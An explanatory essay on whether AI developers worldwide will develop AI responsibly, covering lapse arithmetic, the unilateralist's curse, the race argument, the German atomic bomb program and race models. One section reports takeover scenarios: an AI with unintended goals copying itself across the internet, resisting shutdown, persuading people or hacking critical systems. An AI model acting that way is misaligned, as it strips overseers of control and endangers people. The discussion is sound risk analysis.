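# Uncertainty about whether AI researchers worldwide will develop AI responsibly

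## The worry and the reasoning behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for work that otherwise takes human intelligence, such as writing, programming or planning. For more than a decade, developers have improved these systems mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. The most capable ones come from fairly few companies and laboratories, chiefly in the United States and China. People who study AI safety, and philosophers who write about the long-term future, have asked for years whether all of those groups will take enough care.

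Their worry has two parts: the pace of AI is hard to predict, and responsible conduct everywhere is hard to ensure.

Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It also cites academics who think human-level AI has already arrived, and sceptics who expect procurement and production to slow its effects. A rival's progress is also hard to judge. Intelligence services can count planes and missiles, but they have no similar method for AI, and developers' capability tests are imprecise and often inaccurate.

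Responsible conduct is hard to ensure for more ordinary reasons. Working carefully takes time and money, and outsiders see little of what happens inside a laboratory. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that developers are tempted to free-ride, since each benefits when others invest in safety and would rather leave the expense to them. A government can also sign a safety agreement and continue development in a classified programme. Not knowing how to prevent harm explains only some of the failures. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement by researchers, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and developers need stronger incentives to use them.

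Each difficulty makes the other worse. Suppose outsiders need nine months to notice that a developer has dropped its safety tests and to make it resume them. In that time, a developer that releases a stronger system every three years would release at most one, while a developer that does so every three months would release three. Faster development does not by itself shorten the time outsiders take to notice a lapse. Legislation takes even longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He reckons that AI could go from an amusing toy to something of enormous power in the years that the US Congress can take to act.

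Uncertainty about the pace of AI development does harm of its own. Safety researchers could plan for a fast pace if they knew to expect it. But a careful developer cannot tell whether it has five years or five months for testing, or whether a rival is about to overtake it, and both doubts can make rushing look prudent.

### What responsible development means, and for whom

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give a definition that is still useful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A developer acts responsibly if most people would consider the risks of its system tolerable, given how severe the harms could be, and would also accept the evidence behind those risk estimates. The second condition excludes a developer that skipped its tests and happened to build a safe system. In practice, a responsible developer tests for serious harms before and during use, keeps its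 safeguards in proportion to the danger, and delays release or abandons the project if those safeguards fall short. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility comes in degrees, but they treat it as a yes-or-no matter to simplify the reasoning.

Responsible development costs money that the developer may never earn back. Testing takes staff and months of work. Safeguards can limit what a product does, and a responsible company will not build some lucrative products at all. Losing a head start may hurt the company most, if the first to market can lock in customers and hire the scarce talent. Askell and colleagues point out that late arrivals do better in many industries because they learn from the pioneer's mistakes, and that the pressure to cut corners is weaker if AI turns out the same way. They also warn that describing companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

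The developers that matter most are frontier developers, the organisations able to build AI at or near the highest current level of capability. There is no agreed count of them, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, refers only to "a sizable number of actors". A few dozen worldwide is a reasonable guess, though the number depends on how close to that level a developer must be to count. Many more organisations adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The publisher of such a model cannot recall it, and removing its safeguards costs far less than training a model from scratch.

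The group of leading developers also tends to grow after each advance. The educational programme AI Safety Fundamentals gives an early example. About a year after the American company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model of unprecedented size, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released one about as large. Half a year later, about six developers had such models, including South Korean and Israeli ones. Some researchers thought the Chinese models of that time performed much worse despite their size. Still, a rule that binds only the current leaders may not cover the developers who lead a year later.

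### The arithmetic of one exception

Suppose there are ten frontier developers, and each independently has a 5% chance of serious carelessness over some period. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one serious lapse is about 40%. With twenty developers, it rises to about 64%, even though each one is still 95% likely to avoid a lapse.

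If instead whatever made one developer careless would make all of them careless, the chance of at least one lapse would stay at 5% no matter how many developers there were. But any lapse would then involve all of them.

In practice, developers' lapses are partly correlated. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, use similar methods and copy one another's safety policies, so a blind spot in one is probably a blind spot in several. But they answer to different governments and investors, so a lapse in one country may not be repeated in another. If half of each developer's 5% chance of a lapse comes from a shared cause that affects all developers at once, and the other half from causes specific to that developer, the chance of at least one lapse among ten developers is about 25%.

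The 5% is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. If ten independent developers each have a 1% chance of a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse is about 10%. If each has a 20% chance, it rises to about 89%. The calculation also ignores how developers influence each other. One company cutting corners can push its rivals to do the same, which raises the risk above the independent figure, while a visible accident may frighten the others into taking more care.

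This arithmetic matters most if AI safety is a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer and the others cannot make up for that developer's failures. The usual example is a sea dyke, where water comes in at the lowest stretch and raising the other stretches does not help. Carbon emissions are different because the damage depends on the total, so any one country's cuts help.

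### The unilateralist's curse

The trouble can arise even if no one is careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group of well-meaning actors will do harmful things too often if any one of them can act alone. One of their examples is the Australian rabbit. In the mid-nineteenth century many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits, and almost none did. But in 1859 one of them, Thomas Austin, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

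The model behind the curse is short. A number of actors, *N*, each consider a step whose true value to the world is *V*. None of them knows *V*. Each forms an estimate, which equals *V* plus a random error, and each proceeds if its own estimate is positive. Write *F* for the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error falls below *x*. When *V* is negative, one actor wrongly proceeds with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and the chance that at least one of *N* does so is

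1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Take a step with true value −1, and errors that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An actor goes ahead only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors at least one proceeds 58% of the time, and with ten, 82%. The same formula gives the figures for milder and graver mistakes:

| True value of the step | One actor proceeds | At least one of five | At least one of ten |
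|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

In this model, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth as the group grows. This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased towards action, and the average estimate of a large group is quite accurate. Auctions work the same way, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the goods.

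The bottom rows of the table show that the curse is strong for moderately bad steps and weak for plainly terrible ones, because hardly anyone misjudges the terrible ones. Its strength depends on the size of the harm relative to the spread of opinion about it. If opinion about a step worth −3 were three times as spread out, the numbers would be the same as in the row for −1. This is worrying for AI, because even experts differ so much about the dangers. A natural example is a developer deciding whether to publish an open-weight model, who needs nobody's permission and cannot undo the release.

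Actors who know about the curse can resist it by requiring a higher estimate before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true values of possible steps vary around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them, each of two actors should proceed only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. For the step worth −1, that rule cuts the chance that at least one of four actors proceeds from about 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, reaches a stronger result in a simple case where several researchers each have a private hint about whether publishing a paper would do good. A researcher's choice makes a difference only if all the others have kept silent. Once she treats their silence as evidence against publishing, she keeps silent too, even if her own hint is favourable and the researchers haven't communicated.

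This escape works only if a developer can learn something from its rivals' silence. It will learn nothing if it thinks that it alone has found a new technique, or that its rivals are just slow. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend a broader "principle of conformity", under which actors in such situations should be less ready to act alone. They can pool information, discount their own view, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. An actor that defers may go on disagreeing so long as it complies. The principle also applies to vetoes. If a pause in AI development takes effect only when every developer agrees, the developer most pessimistic about the pause can block it.

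The obvious objection is that lone dissent has often done much good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (Hornbein, 2020) cites Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Stanislav Petrov as examples, and argues that people already face heavy pressure to conform, from the fear of punishment to the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things. Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection themselves, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them.

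They reply that the historical record may make dissenters look better than they were, because their successes were spectacular and their more frequent failures were forgotten. They add that the imaginary vote should perhaps include outsiders, many of whom would have backed Ellsberg. They concede that acting alone may have been good for humanity on balance, but say the curse may still be real. When people were too deferential to authority, a bias towards acting alone would have brought the amount of such action closer to the right level. Where that deference has faded, as they suspect it has in science, the same bias does harm.

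Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks most fields still have safeguards against one person's bad judgment. A chemist can send a doubtful drug candidate forward because years of trials will weed it out, and a market can let entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless. He thinks the curse is a problem where the danger is a rare catastrophe, where regulation is thin, or where the technology is new. He says all three apply to future AI, but expressly excludes the AI of 2016. One commenter on Hornbein's essay made a similar point about technologies with irreversible global effects, and another answered that every age has thought itself exceptional. Both could be right, so the case for worrying about AI has to rest on what the technology can do rather than on a general suspicion of mavericks.

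### "If we do not build it, someone less responsible will"

The curse applies to developers who think a step is good, but another argument leads developers to build the technology even though they think it is dangerous. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, described this argument in TIME in 2023. If a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model should behave, contains a version of the argument. Anthropic believes AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to develop it a calculated bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier.

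The argument assumes that AI will be developed regardless. Karpf (2026) rejects this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation shapes the incentives that drive the companies. He also observes that the firm now urging restraint is winning the race. That is a reason to want someone other than the company to judge the argument, though it does not refute it.

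The premise is much more plausible for some speakers than for others. One company among a few dozen can fairly say that its withdrawal would delay things very little, but a leading government can say this less easily because its choices affect what other governments do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this point in *Against racing to AGI* about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. Racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and stress that a country can influence whether its opponent races. Writing with Rendall in 2026, they judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

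The argument also requires the speaker to be the more careful party. Any developer can believe this of itself, but at most half can be more careful than the median. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful, and Bob can reason the same way about him.

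Whether a careful developer reduces the risk by joining in depends on how it affects careless rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless rival will certainly build a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster if the careful developer stays out, and that the careful developer's system would carry a 5% chance. If the careful developer's entry keeps the rival out, the risk falls from 10% to 5% and the argument for joining succeeds. If both build, and either system could independently cause the disaster, the risk rises to 14.5%. To break even, the careful developer would then have to bring the rival's risk down to about 5.3%, nearly its own level, through example or pressure. When any one system can cause the disaster, an extra careful developer offers no protection unless it displaces a careless one, improves that developer's conduct or builds defences against its system.

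In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that sort of influence. He describes a race to the top, in which Anthropic shows that careful building can succeed commercially and other companies start to compete on safety. He adds that declining to build would either deprive humanity of the benefits or place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. The opposite influence is at least as easy to imagine. As AI Safety Fundamentals explains, a developer that expects others to deploy unsafe AI has a reason to cut corners to deploy first, even if it fully understands the risks, because it thinks its own system would be less dangerous than theirs. Its hurry then gives the others a reason to cut more corners, so the expectation that rivals will be careless can help make them careless.

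### Whether one exception is enough

All of this reasoning depends on the premise that a single careless developer could harm everyone. For that to happen, the harm must be of a kind that spreads worldwide, and the defences against it must fail.

Writers who accept the premise usually worry about one of two scenarios. An AI system with goals its makers did not intend might copy itself across the internet and resist attempts to shut it down. Or someone might use a model to make a weapon, most often a biological one, whose effects cross borders. AI Safety Fundamentals reports that some researchers think one organisation could permanently disempower humanity by deploying a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals. The conditional wording is appropriate because no AI system has yet caused harm on that scale.

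Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that extinction by a runaway AI depends on dubious assumptions and would have to get past many checkpoints at which people could step in. AI needs people to mine its metals, make its chips and run its power stations. A system that could do without them would need a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build, and everyone would see it coming. They compared the contrary view to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. Their remarks on how easily AI models are fooled apply to the models of 2023, but their point about mines and power stations does not depend on how clever the models are.

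It does not cover everything, however. Rendall and colleagues accept that misuse of ordinary AI could cause deaths on a massive scale, and a biological weapon does not require an automated economy. They also argue that a superintelligent system would not have to run the power stations if it could persuade people to keep them running, or hack into critical systems and bargain. They report disagreement about defences. Some analysts fear that AI could find a country's hidden missile submarines and neutralise its nuclear deterrent, while the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on AI systems that seek power against human wishes in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the existential risk is large or that there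 is none. That seems about right, and it means the premise has been neither proved nor disproved.

In the earlier example of ten independent developers, each with a 5% chance of carelessness, the probability of disaster drops from 40% to about 9% if it takes two careless developers instead of one. If one is enough but defences stop four lapses in five, it drops to about 10%. Modest defences can therefore greatly reduce the risk, provided they exist by the time they are needed. AI Safety Fundamentals places the greatest danger in the period after some organisation learns to build powerful AI and before any learns to build it safely. Nobody knows how long that period will be, and it may be impossible to eliminate in advance, since safety researchers may need the dangerous systems to test their methods on.

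## The race against a German atomic bomb, 1939 to 1945

In 1939, physicists who feared an atomic bomb had to guess how far their colleagues abroad had progressed and what those colleagues would do next. Some of the guesses were wrong, and those mistakes helped bring about the first atomic bombs.

Two German chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process physicists named fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons might split more atoms, and the resulting chain reaction could power an engine or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and now lived in New York, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), writes that Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or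 two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they found scientific secrecy repugnant.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard revived the idea in January 1939 and took it to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it might kill you. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, but for Fermi that meant playing down something that would probably never happen, while for Szilard it meant assuming that it would happen and preparing for it.

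On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. He suggested that physicists might have to keep fission results private, and said he would cable if they agreed. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about something else. He remarked that every nuclear laboratory was probably studying fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The group believed laboratories everywhere were chasing the same result, but the historian Spencer Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment.

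The Columbia physicists had their own result by mid-March and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They finished their papers on the 15th, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed to delay publication. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view, and the group asked the journal to wait. Once the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to protect. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that if the Americans could read Joliot-Curie's results and he could not read theirs, he would have to agree to withhold his own.

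Szilard and his friends then organised a serious scheme in about two weeks. Their telegram to Paris on 31 March proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, which left only the French to agree.

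Joliot-Curie's group had several reasons to refuse, which Weart pieced together from their papers and recollections. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If they kept silent and others published, they might lose the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They also expected manuscripts to leak to Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had made the same discovery. In early April they replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, and that they would publish.

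At Columbia, George Pegram, the head of physics, also decided in favour of publishing, and he too relied partly on a mistake. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew of the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was out. But Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

The second French paper appeared on 22 April and estimated three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office on 24 April about the prospect of very powerful explosives, and Georg Joos wrote separately to the education ministry. Weart holds that the French results set off the official programmes in both countries. That is probably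 true of Britain, but *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) traces Joos's letter to a talk on fission that a colleague gave in Göttingen. Germany, whose own chemists had discovered fission, would probably have started a programme before long even without the French results.

Joliot-Curie was not reckless by the standards of the time. He thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, and he was right about the design physicists then had in mind, which needed tons of natural uranium. Szilard's scheme failed because it needed every capable group to agree, and each had reason to doubt the others.

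### From Einstein's letter to the Manhattan Project

In July 1939, Szilard calculated that uranium embedded in graphite might sustain a chain reaction, and began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He asked Albert Einstein to warn the Belgians. After further advice, Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August. Roosevelt received it in October and appointed a committee.

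Fear of Germany did not immediately produce a crash programme. When the committee met, an Army officer told the physicists that a new weapon usually takes two wars to prove itself, though he let them have $2,000 for graphite. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Szilard had campaigned for secrecy, but he now used the threat of publication to get the government's attention. He wrote a paper on how to build a graphite reactor, and Einstein warned that it would appear in print unless someone held it up.

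The German army had moved faster. Within weeks of the outbreak of war in September 1939, it had taken over uranium research, called in leading physicists and drawn up a programme. Germany was ahead in that first year, as some Americans feared.

Other refugees independently came to the same fear. In Britain in 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out that a bomb was feasible if someone could separate enough uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had thought of a bomb as early as February 1939. In an interview in the National Security Archive, he recalled trying to put it out of his mind because he thought scientists shouldn't make weapons, but worrying that German scientists might lack his scruples. He eventually joined the work because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. His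 reasoning was an early form of the argument for building a dangerous technology because someone less responsible will build it anyway.

American anxiety peaked in the summer of 1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before an American bomb could be ready. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany and assumed that its scientists were as able as his own. Compton seems to have sincerely believed this, but it also suited him because he wanted more resources for his programme. That summer the Americans moved from research to production, in what became the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves.

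### What the German programme was doing

Germany, meanwhile, was scaling back its programme. On 5 December 1941, with its armies stuck outside Moscow, the official in charge of uranium research told the institutes that their work was justified only if it was certain to be of use in the foreseeable future. Later that month the army decided to cut its funding and hand the project to a civilian research council. In June 1942, Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist, met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* reports that the scientists told Speer a bomb was possible in principle but that Germany could not realistically produce one in the time available. Germany gave priority to rockets instead.

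Research continued on a small scale. Reed counts about 90 experimental "piles", the forerunners of reactors, built by the end of 1946. About 60 were American and about 20 were German, and none of the German piles reached a self-sustaining reaction.

Historians and participants disagree about how much credit Heisenberg deserves for this. Peierls, quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), blamed poor judgment. He thought the Germans overestimated the size of a weapon because they never carefully worked out how much material it needed. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) is more sympathetic. It holds that Heisenberg correctly saw that a bomb would take enormous industrial resources and many years, and was relieved to escape a moral choice. Both accounts are compatible with the 1942 decision, and neither suggests that Germany was racing to build a bomb afterward.

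The Germans knew very little about their rivals. Wellerstein writes that they thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed. After the war, the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes them trying to remember signs of Allied work. They recalled a former colleague who had been separating isotopes for General Electric in 1940, and a rumour that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden.

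### Whether the withheld graphite result mattered

American physicists eventually kept their secrets, and some historians think one of those secrets held Germany back. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce.

In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but Pegram took Szilard's side this time and Fermi complied. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would make a new element suitable for bombs, now called plutonium. That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin got journal editors to send fission papers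 to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, with no government involvement.

In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured graphite from Siemens and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans relied on heavy water from then on and never obtained enough. Weart argues that if Fermi had published his figure for carbon's neutron absorption, it might have led the Germans to a different approach and conceivably changed the course of the war. Reed also treats Bothe's result as an experimental error that turned the Germans to heavy water.

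Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject much of this account. They translated the German reports and recalculated the measurements. Physicists express how readily a material absorbs neutrons as an area, here in millibarns, and a smaller area means less absorption. Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns for pure carbon, and his colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe measured 9.2 for the Siemens graphite and attributed 1.7 of that to impurities, leaving 7.5 for carbon itself, give or take 1. The modern value is about 3.2.

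Part of the discrepancy came from an old measurement of how carbon scatters neutrons, which Fermi also used and which was too low. Most of the rest came from boron, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million can ruin a reactor. Bothe burned some of the graphite and tested the ash for impurities, but much of the boron escaped during the burning. Fermi had met the same puzzle less than two weeks earlier, and an American graphite expert dismissed the correct explanation when Szilard suggested it. Heisenberg later blamed air trapped between Bothe's graphite blocks. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1% of air would have more than doubled the reading, so there cannot have been much.

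Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon but right about the graphite he had. Park and colleagues' corrected figure for the Siemens graphite is 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite in the reactor that Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. Höcker's limit would just have allowed a reactor using the Siemens graphite, but the reactor would have been impractically large. The Americans owed their better graphite largely to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, which they came across in the winter of 1941–42, and to a wartime priority that put their orders ahead of everyone else's. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

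The German army's February 1942 review is the best evidence against the idea that a secret number decided the matter. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had pointed to boron in April 1941. The review acknowledged that boron had probably inflated Bothe's figure, but it still rejected graphite on the grounds that purer material was practically impossible to make. A former Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied it and that nobody had asked. Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of purification by heat, which would have left the boron in place.

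If Fermi had published his figure for neutron absorption in graphite, it would have agreed with Heisenberg's prediction and contradicted Bothe's measurement, and German physicists might have looked for boron impurities sooner. They would still have lacked the coke needed to make graphite that was pure enough. The secrecy probably delayed German work on a graphite reactor somewhat, but that work would have been very hard anyway.

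Secrecy also worked against the Allies. German scientists stopped publishing on fission once the war began, so the Americans could no longer follow their progress in the journals. This was part of the reason Compton had to guess at German progress in 1942.

### What the Alsos mission found, and who left

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily account for Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of the industrial plant a bomb would need. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but would not treat the question as settled while any definite possibility remained. In February, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race. In June he told some of them that it had been in one "in the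 early part of this effort".

The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how far Germany had progressed toward an atomic bomb. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where several German nuclear scientists had worked at the university. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, went through their papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The U.S. Army quotes him as recalling that this was eight months before the first American test.

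Goudsmit reported to Groves, who was not fully convinced until the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials the following spring. Goudsmit also wanted more confirmation, and at least one member of his team, Gerard Kuiper, was still uneasy in March 1945. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025), a compilation whose editors think Germany got much further than most historians accept, reproduces a letter in which Kuiper warned that the Allies could still lose if "certain high explosives" were ready in time. The letter is not evidence that Germany had a bomb.

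Rotblat, by then at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, learned of the findings late in 1944. The New York Review of Books suggests that Groves told James Chadwick, the head of the British team there, who passed the news on to him. Rotblat already had doubts. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He had stayed because, as *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him, he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he heard that they had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

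Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's wish to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick file of accusations that Rotblat was a spy. Rotblat easily disproved them, but the chief still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. Many of them probably knew as much as he did, since Wellerstein writes that even the scientists at Los Alamos seem to have realised by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target.

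Forty years later, Rotblat gave several reasons why other scientists had stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let someone else decide. This is one man's recollection, and Wellerstein notes that other factors may have contributed to Rotblat's departure. But the motives Rotblat lists are ordinary, and none depended on the threat of a German bomb.

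Some who stayed objected later. In Chicago, where the main problems were largely solved, scientists began to discuss what the bomb would mean for the post-war world, according to the CERN Courier. Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to start the project, organised a petition in 1945 asking President Truman to consider the moral questions raised by using the bomb. The Nuclear Museum says Groves and the military did everything they could to keep the petition from reaching Truman.

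### How far the fear was justified

Until 1942, it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. Germany had excellent physicists and an early start, and Wellerstein judges that it and the United States were then in similar positions. He adds that Compton was right that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. Compton's mistake was to assume they would draw the same conclusion. Given what a Nazi monopoly on the bomb could have meant, it was understandable to assume the worst even if the odds were fairly low.

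Uncertainty about Germany's progress also led the United States to build a weapon that Germany was not building. Szilard, Frisch, Peierls and Rotblat all acted from fear of Germany. The US government had hesitated to spend a few thousand dollars on graphite, and would hardly have had a bomb by 1945 without people like them. Someone would probably have built one eventually, since so much of the physics was public. But the United States originally built the bomb to deter Germany, and then used it on Japan, which had no atomic bomb.

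The case for haste was much weaker by 1944, mainly because it relied on Groves's standard of proof. He would not slow down without proof that Germany had no bomb project, whereas Compton had needed no evidence of one to call for speed. Spies and intercepted reports could never provide that proof, so by Groves's standard only the occupation of Germany could end the race. By then the project had a budget and a workforce, and the United States still had to finish the war with Japan.

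More openness would not necessarily have helped. The German physicists knew just as little about their rivals, but they concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time, and their government felt free to spend its money elsewhere. If each side had seen the other's programme clearly in 1942, the Americans might have been calmer, but Germany might have decided to start racing.

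## Models of rivals who cannot tell what the others will do

In 1942, Arthur Compton correctly judged what German physicists knew but misjudged what they would do with it. An AI developer may likewise not know how capable its rivals are, or may know that quite well and still have no idea whether they would stop if it stopped. Researchers have modelled both kinds of ignorance. In the best-known model of unknown capability, information makes a disaster more likely, while in recent models of unknown conduct it mostly makes a disaster less likely, with one exception.

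All these researchers look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be very bad for everyone, and a game can have more than one.

### Ignorance of capability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ. It also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

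The maximum μ determines how much capability matters. If μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skipping precautions, but if μ is close to zero, the team that skips the most precautions wins.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

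Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra risk ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

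*se*/μ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ/(*en*).

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). For two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) with μ = 1.5, safety is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. For five such rivals, the chance is 70%. Adding teams doesn't change the benefit of a small cut in safety, but each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

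If each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take less care. With two bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *e* = 1) and μ = 1.5, each team's safety level is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

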